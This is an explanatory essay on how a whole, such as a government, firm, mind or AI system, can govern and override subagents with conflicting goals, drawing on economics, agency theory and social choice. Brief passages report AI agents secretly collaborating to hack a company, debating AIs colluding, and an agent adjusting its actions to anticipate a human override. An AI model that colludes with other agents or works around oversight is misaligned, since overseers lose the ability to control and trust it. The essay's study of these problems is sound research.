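# Overriding a subagent: how a larger agent can govern parts with conflicting goals

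## What it means for one agent to contain another

Some agents consist of other agents. A company has departments, which have staff; a state has ministries; and on some accounts a human mind is a collection of conflicting drives. The parts of such a system usually have information that nobody acting for the whole has, and their goals may differ from those of the whole. Economists, political theorists, philosophers, biologists and, more recently, artificial intelligence researchers have studied how the whole can still govern its parts. Much of this work is about whether the whole can overrule a part that chooses something bad for the whole, and what it needs in order to do so.

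One well-measured case is the United States government, where Congress gives most federal offices money that they must commit by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year, or return to the Treasury. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2013) examined 14.6 million federal purchases from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. The last week of the year accounted for 8.7 percent of annual spending, compared with the 1.9 percent it would have had if spending were even. Late purchases also tended to be worse. Among 686 large information technology projects, those begun in the final week had between 2.2 and 5.6 times higher odds of a lower quality score. Offices lose any money they return, and whoever sets next year's budget may take it as a sign that they needed less. An office is therefore better off with a mediocre project than with none, even though Congress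 may not think the project is worth the taxes that pay for it.

### Agents and what they are after

An agent is something whose behaviour we can predict well by supposing that it chooses actions to reach a goal. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called this way of predicting things the intentional stance. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group in Prague on systems composed of people and AIs, uses it as his working definition. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan, he gave the example of a cat chasing a mouse. Saying that the cat is chasing the mouse takes a few words and predicts a good deal, while a physical description of the cat would be enormously long. The definition doesn't depend on consciousness, and a company counts as an agent if describing its goals helps predict what it does.

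A utility function represents an agent's goal by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Actions seldom have certain results, so an agent also needs a way to compare gambles. The standard way is to compare their expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose an office has $100,000 left in late September and can spend it only on a piece of software with a 30 percent chance of working. Working software would be worth $200,000 to the public, and failed software nothing. If the office cares about what its purchases are worth but not where the money comes from, its expected utility from buying, in thousands of dollars, is 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 0 = 60. Returning the money has a utility of 0, so the office buys. Congress values the software as the office does but also counts the $100,000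 of value the money could have produced elsewhere. Its expected utility from buying is 60 − 100 = −40, so it would rather have the money back.

These figures are invented, but they have the shape of the model that Liebman and Mahoney built. They divide the year into two halves. The office chooses spending x₁ and x₂ to maximise

α₁v(x₁) + E[α₂v(x₂)], subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ B.

Here B is the budget, v is the value of spending (each further dollar adds less), α is how useful spending turns out to be in that half of the year, and E is an average over what the office cannot yet know. Congress sets B, and its objective is the same sum with one more term, −λ(x₁ + x₂), where λ is what a dollar costs society. The office cannot tell in the first half of the year what the second will need, so it holds some money back. At the end of the year it spends whatever is left, even on purchases whose marginal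 value has fallen below λ. Liebman and Mahoney deliberately had both sides value projects the same way, so the conflict comes only from the term missing from the office's objective.

A subagent is an agent that is part of a larger agent, and a superagent, or "the whole", is an agent made of other agents. The office is a subagent of the federal government. Congress is also part of that government, but it has authority to act for the whole. In most organisations, the whole overrules a part through another part in this way. Local autonomy is a part's ability to choose its own actions, using its own information, without asking the whole. The office has considerable local autonomy in the model because it learns α before it spends, whereas Congress has to fix B beforehand.

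A part can also belong to more than one whole. Kulveit's Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group describes a team in conflict with the company it belongs to. Both are superagents relative to the individual employees, and they fight over the employees' loyalty, among other things.

### Stopping the act, changing the reward, removing the part

People speak of overriding a part when they mean quite different interventions, and the differences decide what happens the following September.

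The government might cancel the software contract, as it sometimes does. The quality scores in Liebman and Mahoney's data feed into reviews that can end in a project's termination. Only this response, in which the whole replaces, blocks or reverses the part's choice, is an override in the strict sense. The office keeps the same goal and incentive, so without further measures it still has reason to try again.

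Alternatively, the whole can change what the part is rewarded for and still let the part choose. The Department of Justice has special authority to move unused technology money into a fund for the next year's technology spending, which gives its officials a reason to save without anyone vetoing their purchases. Liebman and Mahoney found that only 3.4 percent of the department's technology spending fell in the last week of the year, against 9.3 percent of its other spending. They compared both kinds of spending there and in other departments, and estimated that the right to carry money over lowers the last week's share by 9.5 percentage points. They also found no fall in the quality of the department's late projects, though they warn that this finding rests on few contracts.

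There is no sharp line between changing a part's reward and changing what the part wants. A company pays its employees, for example, but would also like them to be loyal. Kulveit's extreme case is a cult, whose members lose some of their capacity to act for themselves while the group gains it. If asked, the members approve, and their present utility functions agree with the cult's. Anyone who looks only for disagreement between part and whole will therefore find none and judge the cult harmonious. This is a serious problem for any theory that uses the parts' consent to measure how well a whole treats them.

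Finally, the whole can get rid of the part, by closing the office or dismissing its head. Kulveit writes in *Hierarchical Agency* that people sometimes do this to themselves, trying to suppress or even delete some of their own desires, and that a few have something like an "internal dictatorship". He prefers an arrangement in which the desires come to trust the whole. Removing a part ends the conflict, but the whole loses what the part knew and has to find another way to do its work, such as buying the government's software.

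### Whether the whole can, whether it should, and whether the part will let it

Formal authority is a poor guide to whether a whole can overrule its parts. In 2010 Dick Brass, who had run Microsoft's tablet computer group, published an account of how the company's large divisions treated newer projects. *Dick Brass* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2010) relates his claim that in 2001 the vice president in charge of Office refused to modify Word, Excel and Outlook to work properly with the tablet. Anyone who wanted to correct a word in an e-mail had to write it in a pop-up box, which then passed it on to the program. *Why Microsoft Is a Clumsy Innovator* (Bekker, 2010) notes that, by Brass's account, the dominant product groups could stifle a project even when it seemed to have the support of top management. This is one man's account of his own defeated project, and Microsoft's spokesman publicly disagreed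 with it, but the pattern is familiar in large organisations.

A whole that can override a part may still do worse by overriding it. Suppose that in half of all years the office's September project is good, with an 80 percent chance of working and an expected value of 160, and in the other half it is the weak project from before, worth 60. Only the office can tell which kind of project it has. If Congress lets the office buy every time, the whole gains 60 in good years and loses 40 in bad ones, an average of +10. If Congress forbids September purchases, the whole gets 0. So Congress does better to leave the office alone, even though the office will act against the general interest in half of all years. If Congress could tell the projects apart, it would block only the weak ones and average +30. That is 20 more than it gets by leaving the office alone, so 20 a year is the most Congress should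 pay for the office's information.

A larger agent may not get honest information from its parts. Jensen (2003) argues in *Paying People to Lie* that when firms tie pay to budgets or targets, superiors and subordinates both lie while drawing up the budget, which ruins the information the firm needs to coordinate its departments, and then game the results. Parts can resist in this way without open defiance. A part that expects its plans to be cut can pad them, and one that expects its savings to be confiscated can stop saving. In Liebman and Mahoney's model, if Congress reduces an office's next budget by a dollar for each dollar carried over, the office has no reason to carry anything over, so allowing it to do so, the reform that worked at the Department of Justice, would have no effect.

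### Wider scope is not greater power

The definition implies only that the whole includes more than its parts, not that it is stronger, though words such as "top", "higher" and "superagent" suggest that it is. When a critic of Kulveit's essay asked whether the key question was simply whether the agents at the top of the hierarchy have the right goals, Kulveit replied that which agent contains which is completely independent of which is more powerful. He gave the example of a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has members and some agency of its own but is not particularly strong. Any of its members could presumably defy it with little consequence.

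Power can shift in either direction over time. In the cult, it moves up from the members to the group. Speaking to Filan, Kulveit described the opposite failure, in which so much power moves down to the parts that the superagent weakens or falls apart. He also counted cancer as a failure of this system, in which one part breaks the contract. He thinks the two levels can both gain. In a family that works well, he thinks, the members can do more because they belong to it, and the family also has some agency of its own. He leaves open how to measure such a gain on both levels.

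The critic also doubted whether it helps to treat a human mind as composite at all, and the idea seemed to the critic far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. Whether the supposed parts of a mind are agents depends on whether treating them as agents predicts anything, and definitions cannot settle that.

### The search for a common theory

The idea that a person is a group in need of government is at least as old as Plato's *Republic*, which divides the soul into reason, spirit and appetite. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, gave the idea a mechanical form in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In the section called *Conflict*, he describes a child at play in whom one part, Builder, wants to make a tower taller while another, Wrecker, wants to knock it down. Minsky did not expect such a conflict to last. His Principle of Non-Compromise, reproduced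 in Nygren's *Glossary of Terms*, states that the longer an agent's subordinates stay in conflict, the weaker the agent becomes among its own competitors, until others take control. An "agent" in Minsky's sense need not pursue a goal, since his book's *Glossary and Bibliography* defines it as any part of the mind simple enough to understand by itself. In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who work on the theory of agents, discussed the danger that an agent's own subsystems may work against it. In a 2024 essay, Kulveit called for a theory of "hierarchical agency", and in 2025 Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a "scale-free" theory, which would apply equally to a person's drives, the person, and the person's country.

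Kulveit sets three conditions for such a theory. The objects at every level must be of the same mathematical type, so that a whole can also be part of something larger. They must be agents, so the mathematics has to represent something like beliefs and goals. The theory must also be expressive enough to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the whole gains agency while its parts lose it.

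Game theory looks like the obvious candidate, and it falls short at the first condition. In its standard treatment of groups there are players, each with a utility function, and there are coalitions, which are sets of players. The theory assigns to each coalition S a number v(S), the amount its members can secure by acting together. If v({Ann, Ben}) = 10, then Ann and Ben can get 10 between them and may haggle over the split. But the coalition itself has no utility function, and the statement that it wants Ann to be more loyal has no translation into the model. One can promote the coalition to a player. Then Ann and Ben either vanish from the game or stand beside the coalition as separate parties, which is in effect what happens in the budget model, where Congress and the office face each other and nothing in the equations makes either a part of anything. (Kulveit wrote his essay as a dialogue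 with the AI model Claude, and the complaint about players and coalitions is Claude's. Kulveit's own is that game theory describes relations between agents on one level, such as two firms or two countries, and that nothing as good exists for relations between levels.)

Other formalisms have different limitations. Social choice theory, the study of voting and similar procedures, derives a collective decision from individual preferences, but the result is typically a choice or a contract rather than another agent, and the theory can't easily express what the collective wants of its members. A market and its traders do influence each other, but Kulveit finds the permitted interactions too narrow, since the whole system behaves differently when traders can also make deals outside the market. Cartesian frames, Garrabrant's formalism for dividing an agent from its environment, contain no goals.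 Kulveit is more hopeful about active inference, a theory from neuroscience that represents both perceptions and goals as beliefs, though he does not claim that it is adequate yet. A later attempt, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), treats both an agent and its subagents as probability distributions, which partly meets the requirement for a single type.

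Kulveit wants the theory mainly for AI. He told Filan that a system that has learned or been given fifteen conflicting desires will combine them in some way, which its makers may not like. People who share that concern don't have to wait for the theory. The budget model fails his first condition but still predicts both the September surge and the drop in quality. His conditions are best used to check what a given tool leaves out.

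Governing a system of this kind raises problems in a certain order. The first is to determine whether the supposed parts are agents and whether the whole is one, for which philosophers have their own criteria. If the whole builds its parts, it can try to build ones that will not work against it. The parts' goals then need to be combined, into a single utility function if possible and otherwise through votes, vetoes and bargains. The whole needs some goal to judge by before it makes sense to ask when it should overrule a part, and then how to keep the part from resisting. Living bodies, and people trying to control themselves, deal with these problems all the time, so the theory can be tested against what they do.

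## Testing whether the parts, and the whole, are agents

Anyone governing a system with many parts needs to know which parts are agents because agents, unlike other parts, may respond to incentives or react to an override by trying something else. For example, a new bonus scheme may change what a sales department does. Dennett's intentional stance provides a rough test, which is to assume that something has a goal, predict what it will do, and check the prediction.

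Testing for agency is difficult because the tester chooses the goal. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) observe in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that anything counts as an agent under a constant utility function, which assigns every outcome the same number. If a filing cabinet values every outcome at 7, then standing still is optimal for it, and so is falling over. Assuming that the cabinet has this goal never leads to a wrong prediction, but only because the assumption is consistent with anything the cabinet might do.

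A less empty goal may fit an object by accident. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) mention a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. No object could do more to stop the water, and someone who saw only the blocked pipe might suppose that stopping water was the rock's goal. Dennett's requirement that the supposition be useful probably excludes both the cabinet and the rock, but it leaves open how useful the supposition must be. Laurent Orseau and colleagues had proposed measuring usefulness by how much a goal shortens the description of the behaviour. Kenton and colleagues reply that if a system makes only one yes-or-no decision, its behaviour is too short to compress, and that the rock still passes because the measure depends only on what a system actually does.

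### Changing what actions lead to

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe stays as it is when someone widens the pipe, so it is not an agent. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit will set a different price when its customers become more sensitive to price, provided it finds out.

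Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares, which can try to go left or right. The squares are icy. With probability p = 0.75 the mouse ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

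and if it tries to go left, 0.30. So it should go right, but a mouse that simply liked the right-hand side would do the same. To tell the two apart, the experimenter moves the cheese so that q = 0.1. The probabilities trade places, and a mouse that is after the cheese switches to the left. The experimenter can also put the cheese back and make the ice so bad that p = 0.25. The mouse then does best by trying to go left and slipping to the right.

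Two more interventions show why the mouse adapts. The experimenter can decide whether the mouse gets cheese regardless of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means to the cheese. The experimenter can also stop the mouse's choice from affecting where it goes. If the mouse then ignores changes in the cheese's location, it had been adapting for the sake of its choice's effects. Kenton and colleagues turn these checks into an algorithm that uses the results of such experiments to work out which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which decisions belong to the same agent. They prove the algorithm correct under certain assumptions, mainly that every agent chooses the best policy open to it and that the experimenter can change how each variable depends on the others.

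The system must have a chance to learn about the change. It proves little if a mouse with a settled habit goes the old way after the experimenter moves the cheese once. The experimenter has to keep the cheese in its new place over many trials and then look at the habit the mouse ends up with.

The Department of Justice has the right to carry over money for technology, and its technology spending surges only slightly in September. This is close to a result of such a test. Nobody assigned that right at random, so the evidence is weaker than an experiment would give, but it is the kind the definition requires.

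By this test, a thermostat isn't an agent, because if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape an AI system's behaviour, in the same way. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the system generally doesn't once its makers have frozen it. An organisation may have similar parts. A clerk who follows a rulebook to the letter isn't acting as an agent in that job, so an employer who wants different behaviour should talk to whoever writes the rulebook.

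In one example from Kenton and colleagues, a human can replace an AI agent's chosen action with another before it takes effect. They find that the agent's best policy generally depends on how the human does this. If the agent knows that the human will swap left and right, it should choose right in order to go left. A part that passes the test can therefore be expected to take a known override into account.

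Kenton and colleagues admit two weaknesses. First, the algorithm's answer depends on which variables the investigator includes. If the model leaves out the cheese but keeps the mouse's position, the algorithm will label the position as the goal. The second weakness appears when a robot helps a human whose preferences it can't observe directly. The two have the same utility function, and the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The researchers regard this as a mistake and hope to correct it. It is a problem for anyone studying agents made of agents, because the algorithm can't distinguish a whole from several parts that happen to agree.

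### When a group behaves as one agent

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the behaviour of OpenAI agents for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they reported that supposedly isolated agents had worked together for several days to hack the AI company Hugging Face. If such a group is an agent with its own goal, an overseer who checks its members one at a time may miss that goal.

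Jørgensen and colleagues would decide such cases by looking only at behaviour. They count a group as an agent when treating it as one predicts what it does, including what it does after someone interferes with it. By contrast, many philosophers expect the members of a group agent to share intentions or keep track of each other's plans.

They start with single agents. Each variable in their causal models has a mechanism, the rule by which it depends on other variables. A decision's mechanism is its policy. A policy is a best response if no other policy would give a higher expected utility with the other mechanisms held fixed. Something is an agent, relative to a given utility function, if its policy is a best response whatever the other mechanisms are. This definition counts the filing cabinet with its constant 7 as an agent, so they add that a non-trivial agent must behave differently, given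 the same observations, under at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

That excludes the cabinet, but an office that rewrote its purchasing rules whenever the canteen changed its menu would still count as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility function, since its behaviour varies and every policy is as good as any other. Kenton and colleagues' last check rules out this office. The office would keep rewriting its rules even if its purchases had no effect on anything, so it can't be rewriting them for the sake of those effects.

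The next step is to compare two models of the same system, a detailed one that contains the members and a simple one that contains the group. Suppose that a firm has two departments, and that the simple model has only the firm's total spending. The investigator has to specify three things:

- which detailed variables go with which simple one (here, both departments' spending goes with the firm's);
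- how their values translate (departments that spend 40 and 60 make a firm that spends 100);
- how interventions translate (fixing the departments' budgets at 40 and 60 becomes fixing the firm's at 100).

The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if it doesn't matter whether one intervenes first and translates afterwards, or translates first and intervenes afterwards. With V for the detailed variables, V* for the simple ones, τ for the translation of values and ω for the translation of interventions, the condition for every permitted intervention y is

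P(τ(V) after y) = P*(V* after ω(y)).

The correspondence between the simple and detailed models must also hold when there is no intervention. In a strong abstraction, every intervention on a mechanism in the simple model also corresponds to at least one in the detailed model, so every experiment in the simple model could be carried out. The group counts as a collective agent if a valid abstraction represents it as a single agent.

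With these definitions, Jørgensen and colleagues can sometimes prove that a group is not an agent. Their Proposition 16 applies when a strong abstraction translates a detailed model into a simple one that contains a candidate agent. The candidate is not a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold. First, the parts that make it up have independent mechanisms, meaning that each follows one fixed rule whatever happens to the other mechanisms. Second, the translation loses no information about what the candidate observes, so two different observations in the detailed model never become one in the simple model.

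Because the abstraction is strong, any two settings of the other mechanisms in the simple model have counterparts in the detailed model. The parts never change their rules, so they respond the same way to the same observations under both counterparts. The translation between the models doesn't merge any observations, so the candidate also responds the same way under both settings. Since this holds for any two settings, the candidate never adapts.

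The result fails without the condition about observations. For example, an office of clerks might approve every claim that comes with a receipt and reject all others. If 80 percent of claims have receipts in one year and 50 percent in the next, a model that records only that a claim came in will show the approval rate falling from 80 to 50 percent, as though the office had become stricter in response to something. The clerks have not changed their policy, and it appears to change only because the model lumps the two kinds of claim together.

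Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results of this kind could one day give some assurance about AI debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Debate may fail if the systems collude. Proposition 16 is a small start, but it doesn't cover groups whose members adapt, which are the groups that most people worry about.

### A goal that neither part has

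Many reinforcement learning systems have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues model the actor's only goal as getting a high estimate from the critic, and the critic's only goal as being accurate. A firm would have the same structure if its buyer always followed the analyst's top recommendation and the analyst were paid only for accurate forecasts. Neither would be trying to make money for the firm, but if the forecasts were accurate, the firm would still buy whatever would earn the most.

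In the version that Jørgensen and colleagues formalise, the actor chooses action 0 or action 1 once. The world then enters state 0 or state 1, and a reward of 1 may follow. Let s₀ and s₁ be the probabilities of state 1 after the two actions, and r₀ and r₁ the probabilities of reward in the two states. The critic's estimate for an action a is

Q(a) = (1 − sₐ)r₀ + sₐr₁.

The actor's utility is Q(a) for the action it takes, and the critic's is −(R − Q(a))², where R is the actual reward. If s₀ = 0.3, s₁ = 0.8, r₀ = 0.2 and r₁ = 0.9, then Q(0) = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41 and Q(1) = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76, so the actor takes action 1.

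Now an experimenter swaps the rewards, so that r₀ = 0.9 and r₁ = 0.2. If the experimenter also stops the critic from changing its estimates, the actor keeps taking action 1, even though the chance of reward has fallen to 0.34. This is because the actor responds to the critic's estimates and not to the reward itself. If the critic can adapt, its estimates change to 0.69 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0. The critic wasn't pursuing the higher reward either, since an accurate estimate of a low reward would have met its goal equally well.

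Kenton and colleagues had suggested that a simpler model, with one agent that maximises reward, was also accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues prove it. Their simple model leaves out the critic altogether and has an agent that takes action 1 exactly when

s₀r₁ + (1 − s₀)r₀ ≤ s₁r₁ + (1 − s₁)r₀.

The two sides are Q(0) and Q(1), so the simple model and the detailed one always produce the same action, however an experimenter changes the states or the rewards. The simple model is a strong abstraction, and its single agent's utility is the reward.

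In 2019, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that one could reasonably draw a diagram of the system with the critic as its only agent. By the standard analysis of that diagram, the system isn't trying to influence the state of the world or the reward, which is wrong in any ordinary sense of "trying". An overseer who interviewed the parts would make the same mistake. However, the proof covers only a single decision and a critic whose estimates are exactly right. When a real critic misjudges an action, the combined system will follow the mistaken estimate, so "maximises reward" only approximates what a trained system does.

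### Parts that agree and parts that don't add up

Jørgensen and colleagues give a counterexample to the idea, implied by Kenton and colleagues' algorithm, that agents with the same goal must form one larger agent. We can picture it as two departments that each choose between an old computer system and a new one, both with the utilities in this table.

| | Second department: old | Second department: new |
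| --- | --- | --- |
| **First department: old** | 1 | 0 |
| **First department: new** | 0 | 2 |

If both departments use the old system, a department that switches alone lowers its utility from 1 to 0. Staying is each department's best response to the other, so both may keep the old system. A single agent controlling both departments would always pick the new system for both, for a utility of 2. The one-agent model predicts one result while the detailed model allows two, so it fails as an abstraction. If each department instead assumes that the other will follow its lead, both choose the new system and they form a collective agent. Whether they form one therefore depends on how they reason about each other as well as on what they want. Both departments would also welcome an override here, since anyone with the authority to order the switch could double their utility.

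Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of agency, has proposed a toy model in which two players have intent separately but not together. In her model, a decision has intent if some combination of beliefs and utility function makes it the only best decision. Requiring it to be the only best one rules out constant utility functions, under which all decisions tie.

Each of two players chooses heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. Suppose that both toss. The first player's decision has intent, because we can suppose that he wants the two faces to match and believes that the other player will pick the opposite of any face he chooses. He would then expect a utility of 0 from choosing either face and ½ from tossing. The second player's decision also has intent, because we can suppose that she wants the faces to differ and believes that the first player will copy any face she chooses.

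Now treat the pair as one agent with a utility for each of the four possible results. If both toss, the pair's expected utility is

¼[u(HH) + u(HT) + u(TH) + u(TT)].

The expected value of tossing is an average of the values of the four results, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The pair could do at least as well by choosing one result outright. Tossing is therefore never the only best decision, so the pair has no intent. If both players had chosen heads, the pair would have had an intent, such as getting two heads.

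Kosoy called the model extremely simplistic, and it is lenient in one respect, because the investigator can invent any beliefs that would make a decision the best one. But its parts have goals while the whole has none, which is the opposite of the actor and the critic, where the whole has a goal that neither part has.

### Five imaginary countries

Real groups will seldom match a simple model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how far off the simple model is. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each country setting its own level of pollution by a vote. Citizen i of country c has the utility

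a_ci q_c − b_ci q_c² − d_ci Q²,

where q_c is the country's own pollution and Q is the total for all five countries. The first term is what the citizen gains from pollution at home, and the other two are what it costs. Jørgensen and colleagues then intervened on the citizens by lowering their a's by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might.

The simple model has no citizens. Each country is an agent with a utility of the same form, A_c q_c − B_c q_c² − D_c Q², and chooses its pollution in response to the others. Setting the derivative to zero gives

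q_c = A_c/(2B_c) − (D_c/B_c)Q.

A neural network learned from 1,000 examples to translate interventions on citizens into changes in the countries' utility functions. Jørgensen and colleagues then tested it on 500 new interventions and compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicted that pollution would stay at its pre-intervention level. The table gives the average absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

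| Voting rule | Improvement over baseline | Error of baseline | Error of country model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) | 95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | 88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | −9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

Under VCG, citizens report their utility functions, and payments make honesty their best strategy. The country then picks the pollution level with the highest total utility for its citizens. A sum of utilities of the assumed form also has that form, so countries under VCG are agents of exactly the assumed kind, and the remaining error comes from the neural network. The VCG result is therefore mostly a check that the method works. Under median voting, a country adopts the middle one of its citizens' preferred levels. This doesn't guarantee that the country is an agent of the assumed kind, so the 88.6 percent for median voting is more informative.

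Under the third rule, each country draws one citizen at random and acts on that citizen's utility function. The country model does worse than the baseline here, even though Jørgensen and colleagues gave it the citizens' average ratio of d to b to improve its chances. The dictatorship is still about as agent-like as a country can be, because after each draw it does exactly what one person wants. The model does poorly because it uses one utility function across draws that can each select a different citizen.

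The good results don't show that real democracies are agents, either. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity before realism. The simulated countries' utility functions have the same shape as their citizens', which need not be true of real countries. The baseline is also easy to beat, because it ignores the interventions. A neural network that predicted pollution directly, without utility functions for countries, might have done as well, but the simulation doesn't include that comparison. And a low error means only that a country is predictable as an agent, not that it serves its citizens well.

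### What a part can choose

These tests all concern behaviour and goals. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames concern options, and they define exactly what it means for one agent to be part of another. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes a frame as a table in which the rows are an agent's possible acts, the columns are the possible states of its environment, and each cell is the resulting outcome. The environment includes other agents. In an example from Garrabrant's earlier post *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, Alice and Bob together have to choose between cake and pie. Alice is in charge and may leave the choice to Bob.

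| | Bob would choose cake | Bob would choose pie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Alice chooses cake** | cake | cake |
| **Alice chooses pie** | pie | pie |
| **Alice lets Bob decide** | cake | pie |

The table for the team of Alice and Bob has only one column, because Bob is no longer part of the environment. The team can choose cake or pie.

Roughly, one agent is a subagent of another if its choices help determine what the other does. The exact definition uses translations between frames. A translation from the part's frame to the whole's consists of a function g, which turns the part's acts into acts of the whole, and a function h, which turns states of the whole's environment into states of the part's. For every act a of the part and every state f of the whole's environment, the part's act a in state h(f) must have the same outcome as the whole's act g(a) in state f. The part is a subagent if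 each state of its environment equals h(f) for some translation (g, h) and some f.

Alice meets this condition. In both columns, we can translate her first act as the team's choosing cake and her second as its choosing pie. We can translate her third act as the team's choosing cake in the column where Bob would choose cake, and as its choosing pie in the other column. The outcomes agree in both columns, so Alice is a subagent of the team.

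Under the definition, a member is a subagent of its team, and an agent that has made a commitment is a subagent of its earlier self. If Alice promises never to leave the choice to Bob, she loses the third row of her table and becomes a subagent of the Alice who still had that option. People don't normally use one name for these two relations, but Garrabrant defends treating them as one concept, partly because such a simple definition covers both. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that every case of subagency breaks down into these two. The whole first commits itself to some of its options, and the part is then a member of the team that chooses among them. A government takes both steps when it bans September purchases and leaves its offices to make the remaining spending decisions.

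However, the definition has the odd result that the team and the original Alice are subagents of each other. Once Alice has made her promise, it no longer matters what Bob would choose, so her two columns are identical. The theory treats identical columns as one, which makes her table the same as the team's. The team is therefore a subagent of the original Alice, who is also a subagent of the team. This is possible because the theory is only about what agents can bring about. Alice could already secure either dessert by herself, so adding Bob gives her no new outcome.

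In ordinary speech a team is not part of its leader, and that sense of "part" is often more useful for deciding whom to overrule. A frame is also not enough to tell whether something is an agent in Dennett's sense, since even the rock in the pipe has a frame, with a single row. The theory assumes that whoever faces the rows can choose freely among them, and its basic form has no probabilities and needs no utilities.

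## What makes many parts a single agent, according to philosophers

Tests of behaviour can show that a group acts like one agent, but not whether a particular override was the group's own act. Christine Korsgaard (1999), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, imagines a Spartan who attacks an Athenian. We wouldn't conclude that Sparta was going to war with Athens unless the attacker was a soldier directed by Sparta's rulers. Likewise, a government office loses its software whether Congress cancels the contract or a rival department sabotages it, but the government has overruled one of its parts only in the first case, since the sabotage is just one part beating another.

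The same doubt arises about a single person. Suppose a surgeon has forbidden a patient to drink before an operation. That night the patient is very thirsty and has a glass of water beside her bed, but she doesn't drink it. Perhaps she overruled her thirst, or perhaps her fear of complications was simply stronger. Philosophers disagree about what would make the refusal her own act.

### Three judges and two premises

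A court can reach a verdict that most of its judges reject, even if no judge cheats or uses authority over the others. In an example that Christian List analyses, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law he is liable (R) if and only if he did a certain thing (P) and had a contractual obligation not to do it (Q).

| | P: he did it | Q: he had an obligation not to | R: he is liable |
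| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Judge 1** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Judge 2** | yes | no | no |
| **Judge 3** | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

Although each judge is consistent, the majority accepts both grounds for liability but rejects liability, which contradicts a law that all three judges accept. This is the discursive dilemma, and it need not be rare. If each judge decided each ground by tossing a coin, it would arise in 6 of the 64 equally likely combinations, or about 9 percent.

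Pettit's *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* describes two procedures a group can use. If the judges vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow, the court finds the defendant liable. If they vote only on the conclusion, he goes free, but the court can't explain why, because a majority accepts each premise needed to hold him liable. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) retells a more extreme case of Pettit's, in which three employees consider a pay sacrifice. If each thinks the proposal fails a different one of three criteria, all three oppose it, but for each criterion, two of them think the proposal meets it. Voting on the criteria would therefore commit the group to a sacrifice that none of its members supports.

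No procedure lets the court answer all three questions consistently, apply the law, and agree with most of the judges on every question. If it accepts P and Q, it must accept R, which two judges reject. If it rejects R, it must also reject P or Q, and two judges accept each of those.

In 2002 List and Pettit proved a more general result about procedures that accept any consistent set of judgments from each member, give all members equal weight, and treat all propositions alike, so that the same pattern of votes always produces the same answer. No such procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments on connected questions like these. A court could avoid the problem by letting one judge decide everything, but then its judgments would just be that judge's. List and Pettit infer that, to be rational, a group must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject, and they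 take this as a reason to regard such groups as agents with minds of their own.

Individualists, who hold that the court contains only individuals, reply that the verdict comes entirely from individuals, since individual judges cast the votes and individuals chose the rule for combining them. List and Pettit can answer that the court's view on liability still doesn't follow from the judges' views on liability alone. In another court, judges 2 and 3 might both accept P and reject Q. The judges would again split one to two on R, but a majority would now reject Q, so a court that votes on the premises would find for the defendant. The two courts reach opposite verdicts although their members split the same way on liability. Individualists can accept this, because each verdict still follows from the judges' views on all the questions, together with the rule.

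*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* makes the dispute empirical by examining how later cases treat United States Supreme Court decisions. When the Court faces a discursive dilemma, it may state premises that only a minority of its members support, while a majority supports a different rationale. If the stated premises and the majority's rationale carry equal weight as precedent, that would imply that the Court has a mind of its own. If the majority's rationale carries more weight, the Court's apparent mind may reduce to the minds of its members. This is a good way to find out how lawyers think of the Court, but the verdict binds the parties to the case either way.

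It also matters less than one might expect in deciding whose act the verdict is. In the court that votes on the premises, judges 2 and 3 lose because the procedure relies on judge 2's own vote on P and judge 3's own vote on Q, not because judge 1 is stronger.

### Agents larger and smaller than a human being

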